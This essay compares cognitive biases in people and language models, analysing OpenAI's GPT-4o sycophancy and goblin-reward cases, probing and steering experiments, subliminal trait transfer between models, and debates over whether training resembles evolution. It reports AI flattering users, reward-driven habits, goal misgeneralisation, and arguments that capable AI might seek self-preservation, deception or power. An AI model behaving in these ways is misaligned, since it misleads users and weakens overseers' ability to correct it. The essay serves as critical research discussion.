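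The explanation is still plausible, because Sharma and colleagues had already found that raters mildly prefer answers that agree with the user. Outsiders could see the flattery in their own conversations, but OpenAI did not publish the training signals, the test results or any measurement of how much sycophancy had increased. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, let behavioural problems block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

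### Goblins

The goblin fault was much less harmful, but OpenAI traced it in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

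The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, which probably explains some of the goblin mentions.

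OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the difference in scores, which need not have been large. A 175% rise in a rare word multiplies its odds by about 2.75, and in the reward formula with β = 4, an advantage of only 0.25 points would be enough to produce that rise.

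The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change in answers without those instructions. But during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. A real model uses the same internal numbers for every style, so adjusting them for one style can change the others. Here, training seems to have made creature metaphors more likely in general.

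Reusing the model's answers could then spread the habit further. OpenAI uses some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for instruction tuning. If those examples mention goblins, the model becomes more likely to mention them and can produce more such examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the tuning data for GPT-5.5. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

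OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for clearly relevant creatures (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

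This instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can look for the habit, but they can't check the rewards or the training data. OpenAI's account includes no results from a model trained entirely after the repairs, so it doesn't show whether removing the reward and filtering the data were enough.

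It is also unclear where the goblin metaphors first came from. Reinforcement learning can make them more frequent only if the model sometimes writes them already, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Some readers suspected that the source was an influential AI blog that had called GPT-5 a "research goblin", but people had reportedly noticed goblins in April 2025, months before that post. The training corpus no doubt contains many mentions of goblins, but it must also contain many of dragons, so their presence there does not explain why the model favoured goblins.

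OpenAI also doesn't explain why the Nerdy reward favoured these creatures, or say whether the scores came from human ratings, another model's judgements or something else. Counting mentions of goblins in answers from the base model and from the model after each later training stage would show when the habit began. Asking people to compare Nerdy answers with and without goblins would show whether people liked the mentions.

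### How much of the distortion was human

Human behaviour explains much of the bias in the health care algorithm. Unequal access to care and unequal treatment led to lower spending on Black patients, and the designers chose to predict spending. The algorithm reproduced this disparity accurately, but using cost to stand for illness made it score Black patients as if they were healthier. This could happen without anyone believing that they were. The error shrank when the researchers changed the target.

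In the GPT-4o case, the human bias was probably users' preference for agreeable answers. But a user who gives a thumbs-up to a kind reply isn't asking for a chatbot that encourages impulsive decisions. OpenAI chose how much weight to give these ratings, and reinforcement learning could then produce more flattery than users wanted.

The human contribution is hardest to identify in the case of the goblins. People wrote the Nerdy instructions and wanted a playful style, but there is no evidence that anyone wanted more mentions of goblins. If human raters did enjoy them, the original reward reflected a human taste, but training would still have caused the spread to other styles. Mentioning goblins often doesn't violate any norm of logic or probability, so it is a bias only in the statistical sense.

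None of these faults is a standard cognitive bias such as framing or anchoring, so they provide little evidence about whether models inherit those biases from people. They do show that errors often can't be classed as either human or artificial, because an error can begin with something people did or liked and still take a form that no person intended.

### What case reports can't show

We can't tell from these cases how common such faults are, because nobody knows how many similar systems have been free of them. Some evidence suggests that the use of cost as a proxy in health care was widespread. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, and industry estimates suggest that tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year. But Obermeyer and colleagues measured the racial disparity in only one algorithm, so the 200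 million is not an estimate of how many people such bias affects.

Published cases are also skewed towards faults that are easy to notice. "Goblin" is an unusual word, so users remembered it and OpenAI could count it. If a stray reward had made ChatGPT slightly too optimistic about people's business plans, no single conversation would have revealed it, and a search for unusual words would have missed it. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days, but a milder version might have stayed in use. No doctor or patient could have seen the racial disparity from one score, and the researchers found it by linking the scores of nearly 50,000 people to their medical records.

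Searching for a cause after the event can also turn up a coincidence. OpenAI does not say how many datasets or reward signals it examined in the goblin investigation. If there were 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them. A reward with no real tendency to favour the creature words would still favour them in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. Such a result would be notable if OpenAI had checked only one reward signal, but if it had checked 50, there would be a roughly even chance of finding at least one. A coincidence is much less likely here because the concentration of goblins in the Nerdy style independently pointed to the same reward.

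Self-reporting is also a problem, because a company decides which faults to describe and which evidence to release. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is more believable where it embarrasses the company, such as its admission that it launched the model despite its testers' doubts. The goblins were funny and mostly harmless, so OpenAI risked little by writing about them. It might be less willing to publish as much detail about a fault that had seriously hurt people. Press coverage isn't necessarily an independent check, since The Decoder based its report on OpenAI's own.

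The hospital audit avoided much of this problem because outsiders chose what to investigate and could change the target themselves. An equivalent audit of a chatbot would require the company to give outside researchers its training data, its reward signals, and enough computing power to retrain the model with one signal removed.

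## Attempts to remove biases from models and from people

Researchers who can't retrain a system with one training signal removed can still try to correct its biases, and how a bias responds gives a clue to what sustains it. If a one-line warning removes the bias, the model could already answer better and only needed a cue. If the bias survives every warning, its cause is probably something that a prompt doesn't affect. This is weaker evidence than a training experiment, because a correction can work without reversing whatever caused the bias.

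### Looking for a bias inside a model

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried both warnings and changes to models' internal activity. They sorted biases into four families and used an existing set of tests for each. For judgement biases, such as anchoring, they used the tests by Malberg and colleagues. Information-processing biases arise from how a problem is presented, as when a model prefers whichever of two answers comes first. Social biases are stereotyped guesses about ambiguous situations. Response biases are habits in answering opinion questions, such as picking the first option.

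GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B showed all four biases to some extent. The order of two answers decided the models' choice between them in 30 to 66% of cases. On opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77 to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance.

Warnings affected the four families of bias very differently. Telling models that the order of the options was random raised their score for ignoring position by 40.5 points. Telling them to avoid stereotypes raised accuracy on the social questions by 5.9 points. Warnings hardly changed the information-processing biases, and they lowered accuracy on the judgement tests by 4.4 points.

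The largest of these improvements is hard to interpret, because the version with the warning also shuffled the options. Suppose a model answers that living standards will get better, and "get better" is normally the first option. If that option moves to the end, the model will pick the first option less often while still giving the same answer. The score is also highest when a model picks the first option half the time, so a model that answered these questions at random would score only 0.74 out of 1.

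The judgement result averages gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the one the model gave without the element meant to cause bias. A warning that changed answers for some unrelated reason could therefore appear to have backfired.

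Huang and colleagues used probes to look inside Llama and Qwen. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, here the probability that the prompt encouraged a bias.

The first probes were over 99% accurate even at the start of the network, where a model has barely begun to process the text. They had only learned to detect a warning that appeared in one of the two kinds of prompt. The researchers then put advice about the same mental shortcut in both kinds, stating in one that such shortcuts usually give reasonable answers and in the other that they can cause systematic errors. Average accuracy was still 97.8%, and the researchers concluded that models represent biases as distinct directions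 in their activations.

That conclusion goes too far. The two prompts still contained opposite advice, so a probe could succeed by detecting which advice was in the prompt, without predicting whether the model's answer would be biased. For social biases in Llama, the probe performed best at layer 2 of 80, and the researchers themselves had treated high accuracy in early layers as a sign that a probe was detecting surface wording.

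Next, they tried to suppress the biases by steering, which means altering the activations while a model is answering. They averaged the activations for the prompts that encouraged a bias, subtracted the average for the prompts that discouraged it, and called the difference v. They then replaced a layer's activations h with

h′ = h − α × v

where α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, steering cut the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%.

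Steering seemed to have little effect on Llama's other abilities, as its average score on 25 other tests changed by less than one percentage point. In Qwen, steering against judgement biases lowered the average by 19 points, and accuracy on one set of medical questions by 50.5 points. But the tests of Llama's other abilities used an α of only 0.1, which reduced the bias score by just 0.05 to 0.09, whereas its biases fell by 26 to 30% with α between 1.6 and 3.0. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the larger reduction would leave Llama's other abilities almost unchanged.

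As a control, Huang and colleagues also steered the models in 100 random directions. In eight comparisons, covering four families and two models, the learned direction never did significantly better than the random ones, and in three it did slightly worse. A direction learned from one family also worked about as well on the others. Steering seems to reduce bias by disturbing the model in general, which may weaken any regular behaviour, including good behaviour. In an early trial, strong steering removed all the measured bias, but much weaker steering was enough to cut accuracy on ten questions like "What is the capital of France?" from 100% to 6.7%.

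The researchers divide the biases into deep ones, which resist warnings and need strong steering, and shallow ones, which later training produced. Some biases did respond better to warnings, but if steering in random directions works equally well, the strength of steering needed is weak evidence of what sustains a bias. The researchers also say response biases have no human counterpart, but their tests cover the tendency to agree with statements and the effect of the order of options, and survey researchers have long known that people show both.

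### Could you be wrong?

A simpler method is to ask a model to criticise its own answer. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) took this idea from research on human decisions and tried it on GPT-4o. In one conversation, the model took a word-association test adapted from Bai and colleagues and assigned every family word to Sara and every career word to John. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

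Another question concerned a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented to see whether models would admit ignorance. GPT-4o chose an answer, then said the disorder appeared to be fictional when challenged. Hills also asked about the claim that too much choice makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied. GPT-4o explained the effect and described a famous experiment with jam, but mentioned failed replications only after the follow-up question. An analysis of 50 experiments had put the average effect at almost zero.

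Hills ran each conversation more than ten times with similar results, and found much the same in models from three other companies. But he had no control condition. Asking "Could you be wrong?" encourages a model to say yes, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that a user's doubt could make a chatbot admit to mistakes it hadn't made. A useful prompt must make a model abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the prompt leads it to correct half of its 20 mistakes. If it also changes one in ten of its right answers to wrong ones, its score rises only to 82.

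A controlled test would ask the question after both right and wrong answers and score the revised answers. It would also need a comparison prompt, such as "Please answer again", because a second attempt might help by itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) similarly warns that apparent improvements in models' self-knowledge may come from the wording of a prompt or the quirks of a benchmark. The closest controlled evidence comes from OMIT, where making models argue against their first answer before answering again increased omission bias.

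Hills's published title is more cautious than the original. According to the reference list in *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), it now describes such prompts as helping models "identify their own biases", whereas the earlier title referred to debiasing them. The demonstrations support the newer wording better, though even that may overstate the models' insight.

GPT-4o can describe omission bias in detail and still show it, because describing the bias and deciding a moral dilemma are responses to different prompts. A question about omission bias resembles a psychology textbook, where an accurate description is likely to come next, while a moral dilemma resembles advice or an argument, where a textbook definition seldom does. Pretraining scores the two continuations separately and does not penalise inconsistency between them.

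Hills adds that a model can evaluate an idea only after the idea has appeared in the text. When he gave GPT-4o a moral dilemma and asked whether it could be wrong, it first listed more familiar moral biases. It mentioned omission bias only after he repeated the question. By then it had given its verdict, so its description of the bias could affect only a later answer.

A correct description also doesn't show that a model has examined its own workings. GPT-4o's remark about stereotypes is probably true, but it could have written the same sentence about someone else's list. People have a similar problem, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that anchoring persists even in people who have been warned about it.

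### Training people

Psychologists have tried similar prompts on people. In an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig that Hills describes, people estimated the answer to a factual question, considered why they might be wrong and made a second estimate. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as when people just guessed twice. Averaging probably explains part of the improvement, because two different errors can partly cancel even if the second estimate is no better than the first.

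Early attempts to train people out of their biases mostly failed. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports more success with a single training session. In two experiments, participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched an instructional video. One experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), blaming people's character for what their situation made them do, and thinking oneself less biased than others. The other covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does.

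The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% after two months or more. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. Participants also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not taught. The games worked better than the videos, so practice and feedback seem to help more than explanation alone, which fits the idea that knowing about a bias is not enough to stop it.

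Critics objected that debiasing training might improve people's performance on tests that remind them of it but not their ordinary decisions. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this with 290 graduate students on professional courses. The students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing that it measured confirmation bias. Some happened to be trained before the case and others after it. Those trained before it were 29% less likely than the others to choose the worse option, which fitted the initial hypothesis.

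This answers the objection about reminders fairly well. It doesn't settle whether training improves real decisions, because the students were doing coursework with no money or lives at stake. The timetable determined who trained first, rather than random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment also covered only one bias, and two of its three authors had worked on the original training.

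### When many judges make the same mistake

In McNeil's experiment on lung cancer, the wording changed the choices of some physicians but not others. A patient who asks several doctors therefore has some protection against one doctor's bias. How much protection depends on how far the doctors' errors coincide. If n judges have errors of variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

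σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 judges' estimates reduces the variance to 1% of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of 0.5 it never falls below half, however many judges there are.

Asking many copies of one model the same question does not reduce its bias, because the copies all have the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Random sampling can make two copies answer differently, but both draw their answers from the same probabilities, so asking a hundred copies only measures the bias more precisely.

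Using different models may offer only limited protection against bias, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed.

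These comparisons probably exaggerate how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If two models err independently, each choosing among the three wrong answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they will still agree 54% of the time when both are wrong (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement among accurate models, since two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error.

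People agree on tempting wrong answers too. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about the two hospitals, 74 of 95 students were wrong, and 53 of them made the same mistake. Two students picked at random from the 74 would have given the same wrong answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the two possible mistakes had been equally common. This is a single question that psychologists devised to mislead people, so it shows that human errors can be correlated, but not whether people in general agree more or less than models. People also share languages, schools and newspapers, which can spread a mistake among people who have never met.

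Kim and colleagues did not give human participants the questions they gave the models. They cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. This suggests that models are less varied than people, but giving similar creative answers is not the same as making the same errors.

Shared culture therefore weakens the contrast between people and a collection of different models. It has much less effect on the contrast between people and copies of one model, because even siblings with the same upbringing have different brains and memories.

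The practical effect could be large. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, all 20 would have rejected only about 0.3% of them (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good human recruiters would also have agreed about them. But an applicant whom the models wrongly marked down would have had little chance of an interview at any firm.

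### Traits passed from model to model

Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote, so a new model can pick up an older one's biases, much as the goblins returned in GPT-5.5. The simplest way this happens is that the new model learns the bias from what the text says. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses the term "bias inheritance" for social biases that spread in this way.

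In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described how one model can pass a trait to another through data that doesn't mention it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often.

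*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect but found it uneven. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Yet Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Ministral showed almost no effect.

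Researchers disagree about how much this depends on the training method. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 0.9% when the instructions gave it a different name and maker.

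Calling subliminal learning an artifact now looks too strong. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent when they trained all the weights, but that adding a penalty for large changes could bring it back. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect by training all the weights of Pythia, a small model.

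Tang and colleagues also showed that the teacher and student need not be versions of the same model. When they were versions of the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any student in the comparison group did, and among those students the typical increase was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo, only 14% of students did so, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. In Pythia, the frequency of each number carried much of the preference. Random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect.

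*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when a trait reached the first student model in a chain, it faded only slowly in later models.

These experiments transmitted preferences for particular animals and politicians, not framing effects or anchoring, so they don't show that a cognitive bias would spread in the same way. If one did, searching the training text for biased statements would not reveal it.

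### People and models compared

The table lists the differences and the evidence for them. The evidence on the sources of bias in models and on recurrence is the weakest, because it comes from a few experiments, many of them on small or old models.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of bias | Tversky and Kahneman's experiments point to mental shortcuts. Haselton and Nettle add the past costs of different mistakes, which are harder to test. | Caliskan and colleagues traced stereotypes to text. For errors of judgement, Itzhak and colleagues' results point to the base model, and those of Cheung and colleagues to later training. |
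| Variation between individuals | People differ but share tendencies. Over half of the students made the same mistake on the hospital problem. | Copies have identical weights. Different models also err alike, and Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on wrong answers in one group. |
| Access to the mechanism | Introspection is a poor guide. Evidence cited by Huang and colleagues shows that people anchor even after a warning. | Researchers can read and change every activation, but the directions that Huang and colleagues found worked no better than random ones. In Hills's demonstrations, models described biases only when asked. |
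| Means of correction | Each person needs training. Morewedge and colleagues found that one session with a game reduced bias by at least 24% two months later. | One retrained model can replace every copy. Warnings are cheaper, but in tests by Huang and colleagues they helped with some biases and seemed to worsen others. |
| Risk of recurrence | Part of the benefit of the games had faded after two months, and new people arrive untrained. | OpenAI's goblins returned in a later model. Tang and colleagues passed preferences on through numbers, most strongly between versions of the same model. |

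## Whether training resembles evolution

Haselton and Nettle trace some human biases to natural selection, and many writers on AI describe training as a kind of evolution. If those writers are right, a trained system could develop something like instincts that nobody wrote or chose. But people compare training with three different things, often within one argument, and the comparisons predict different errors.

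A woman's fear of snakes could come from evolution, experience or culture. She may have been born ready to learn it, because ancestors who learned it quickly left more children. A snake may have bitten her when she was six. Or she may never have seen a snake and have picked up the fear from her parents and from stories. Each of these three sources has a supposed counterpart in AI.

| | What changes | What determines the change | Supposed counterpart in AI |
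|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | How common each gene is | Which animals survive and reproduce | Training as a whole, with a score in place of reproduction |
| Learning in one lifetime | Connections in one brain | Rewards, and errors in what the brain expected | Reinforcement learning, with a reward model or a rule in place of the brain's reward circuitry |
| Culture | What people believe, say and write | What people teach and copy | The corpus, with a model in place of the child |

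If a language model overestimates the danger of snakes, culture is the obvious explanation.

### The argument from contraception

The best-known use of the evolution analogy concerns goals rather than biases. It runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring and the extra offspring that relatives have thanks to its help.
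2. The people who resulted pursue other things. They enjoy sex, for example, and use contraception to avoid having children.
3. So a system selected by a target need not pursue that target.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a learned system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. In their terms, a person is a mesa-optimiser produced by natural selection, and the person's objective can differ from that of natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devoted a chapter to the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they use it to challenge the intuition that developers who keep selecting friendly answers will end up with a friendly system.

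One example is enough to establish that AIs need not pursue what their training selects for. The forum post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this conclusion but rejects a bolder one, that AIs *will not* want whatever their training selects for. This seems right, since a single case is very weak evidence of how often something happens.

Selection and reinforcement learning do share some mathematics. Suppose that dark moths leave four surviving offspring each and pale moths leave three, and that colour passes unchanged from parent to offspring. Let p_t(g) be the share of the population with variant g in generation t, and w(g) the average number of offspring it leaves. Then

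p_{t+1}(g) ∝ p_t(g) · w(g)

Each generation multiplies the odds that a moth is dark by 4/3. If half the moths are dark at the start, 88% are dark after seven generations. The reward formula has the same form, with exp(β · r) in place of w. In both, a variant becomes more common because it scored well, whether or not the moth or the model knows the score or intends to raise it.

A high reward shows that a system did the right thing in training, but several different mechanisms could have produced that behaviour, and they may produce different behaviour later. This part of the evolution argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on evolution. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the right instead of looking for the coin, is an example from a system that people trained.

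The formulas leave out how evolution and training each find variants worth keeping. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the animal, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, calculates which way to adjust each of the network's internal numbers to improve the score.

### What dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the comparison fails at a deeper level because nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year human generation, while natural selection makes one small adjustment to the gene pool. Culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it outlived them, culture would advance about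 100,000 times faster than genes.

Pope mainly disputes the "sharp left turn", a prediction that the abilities of AI systems will suddenly increase while their good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect this often cite the sudden rise of human civilisation. Pope argues that civilisation rose suddenly because culture removed a bottleneck, and that AI training has no such bottleneck because each adjustment stays in the weights. Researchers have built systems in which an outer training process shapes an inner learner. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner learner as on the outer process, far below the ratio of billions that Pope attributes to evolution.

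The same difference affects the example of contraception. In the usual account, evolution trained people in one environment and they then behaved differently in another, like a chatbot that misbehaves after its release. Pope objects that nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts afresh and learns from the world around it, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs. Comparing them can't show what happens when one trained system moves to a new environment.

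People can carry wishes formed in one environment into another where acting on them has different results. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, and many of the women who took it had grown up without it. They kept the wishes they already had, but acting on them now led to fewer children. Natural selection also shaped the reward circuitry that trains each brain, and that circuitry rewards sweetness and sex rather than reproduction itself. A developer who designs a reward could similarly leave out what matters. If every training run depends on its own data and rewards, developers have to get both right for each new model.

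Pope concludes that the gap between human values and fitness is no evidence about AI, which seems too strong. If people had turned out to care most about how many descendants they had, anyone who trusted training to instil the right goals would surely have cited this as support. The fact that people don't should therefore count as evidence against that view, though perhaps not much.

Pope's distinction may matter more for biases than for goals. A genome has to work wherever a person grows up and whatever language they speak, so it can pass on little more than general tendencies, such as a readiness to fear snakes. Training directly changes the network that produces the answers, so it can instil habits as specific as mentioning goblins or favouring whichever answer comes last. We should therefore expect some of a model's errors to be more specific than anything a person could inherit.

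### Fitness as a measure and as a goal

Another objection is that natural selection never favoured fitness itself. Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and lets only the palest mate. The genes for paleness will have the highest fitness because they are the ones that are passed on. But the breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to describe her as trying to maximise fitness. Fitness measures how strongly her choices favoured the pale moths.

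The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting, except that the favoured colour can change. Selection for fitness can therefore favour opposite traits at different times. In England, dark peppered moths became common in sooty industrial areas, and pale ones recovered when the air got cleaner. Some bacteria evolve a poison along with an antidote. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that stop. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, after which making the poison gives an advantage again.

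On this view, natural selection gave people a mixture of particular desires, such as those for sex, children and status. People still have these desires, and modern life has only changed which ones outweigh the others. If so, an AI system selected for a particular behaviour should tend to keep it, which is the reverse of the lesson usually drawn from evolution.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that selection favoured dark moths in soot and pale moths in clean air because, in each case, birds ate fewer of them. Survival and reproduction are common to both episodes, so they are better candidates than colour for what selection favoured. Similarly, a program that learns by playing against improving opponents has to keep changing its tactics, although it is always rewarded for winning. The breeder's case is different because her taste determined the moths' fitness.

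Contraception is a weaker example than it looks, because people limited family size long before modern methods, sometimes by letting newborns die. Infanticide was never equivalent, though, because the mother still went through the danger and effort of pregnancy. *A lot of people want kids*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a better example. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, and people compete much harder for promotions and Ivy League places than for the chance to donate. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate sperm, because it is such an easy way to have more of them.

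The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe the facts. People have kept many of the desires that selection favoured, but they do not pursue the result that made those desires useful. The CoinRun agent likewise kept its old habit and missed the coin. A designer needs to know whether the training record shows which habit a system has learned.

We need only the first half of this description to explain an evolved bias. Someone who jumps away from a stick has kept a habit that was once useful, and we can explain the jump without attributing any goal to evolution. The dispute about whether fitness is a goal therefore hardly matters for explaining anchoring, though it matters a good deal for predicting what goals AI systems will have.

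### Counting people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell denies that evolution's experiment with intelligence failed. Humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence often led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find traces of others that had died out that way, such as, in Cannell's example, the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early relatives of the elephant, but there are none.

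Commenters on the post replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene can therefore spread while the species dies out. Suppose that carriers of a gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene harms everyone as it becomes more common. Non-carriers leave an average of 1.05 surviving offspring when the gene is rare, but 0.85 when nearly everyone has it. Carriers always do better, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. Each individual then leaves an average of 0.935 offspring (0.85 × 1.1), and the population shrinks by 6.5% a generation.

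Cannell considers this a quibble, because the outcome people fear from AI is extinction, which would score zero, while humans do well by any reasonable measure. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls humanity an evolutionary failure. But we know of only one species that has developed advanced technology, so the absence of ruins from others is weak evidence about whether they would have flourished.

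Human reproductive success also depends on billions of people wanting different things, so some can choose to have no children while others have many. Copies of one model would lack this variety, so a bad goal in one would be shared by all. Population size also doesn't show how well people judge, since a species can multiply while most of its members neglect base rates.

### Better evidence than evolution

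*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a strong argument that natural selection and training shape different things. Natural selection shapes a genome, which has to build a brain that will learn in unknown surroundings. To make every adult want more descendants, the genome would have to specify that abstract idea in advance for people of any upbringing. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network itself. The closest equivalent to evolution's task would be producing a well-behaved model by choosing only its architecture and training settings, with no control over the data, and nobody is trying to do that. Evolution's failure to instil a desire for more descendants is therefore weak evidence that developers will fail at their easier task.

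The post also argues that the analogy is out of date. In 2005, when there were few capable AI systems to study, evolution may have been a reasonable guide. Researchers can now train a system, change its circumstances and see what it does. Almost any direct evidence of this kind would outweigh an average from a very broad class of events, just as someone estimating the casualties of a particular war should look at the armies involved.

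One answer is that evolution was only an illustration, and that the underlying argument, that we cannot tell from good scores how a system achieves them, does not depend on it. Another is that today's models may not yet have the abstract, long-term goals the argument is about, in which case experiments on them can't settle what more capable systems will do. The second answer is somewhat persuasive about goals but does not apply to biases of judgement, because current models already have those and researchers can test them directly.

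### Machines without ancestors

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2019) argue that the greed and domineering behaviour some people fear in AI are vices of evolved creatures. They say that animals developed a survival instinct because they had to survive, that this instinct leads to an impulse to dominate others, and that AI systems never needed that instinct. In a passage quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, LeCun says that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

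The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, describe two replies. The first is instrumental convergence: self-preservation, resources and power help with almost any goal, so a capable system would seek them whatever its goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." This reply doesn't require the system to have an evolutionary history, but it does require one that plans ahead and can take into account that someone could switch it off. The resulting self-preservation would also differ from the evolved kind, since a robot that protected itself only in order to fetch coffee would have no reason to keep doing so after delivering it.

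The second reply is that AI systems do undergo natural selection. Boudry and Friederich attribute it to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, some variants must do better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI development seems to meet all three, because companies build many systems, some succeed, and later systems copy their features. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to favour systems that deceive people and seek power.

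Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside and reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. Hendrycks's argument works only if selection is blind, but people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals in the wild. AI is domesticated by the usual biological test, which is whether humans control reproduction.

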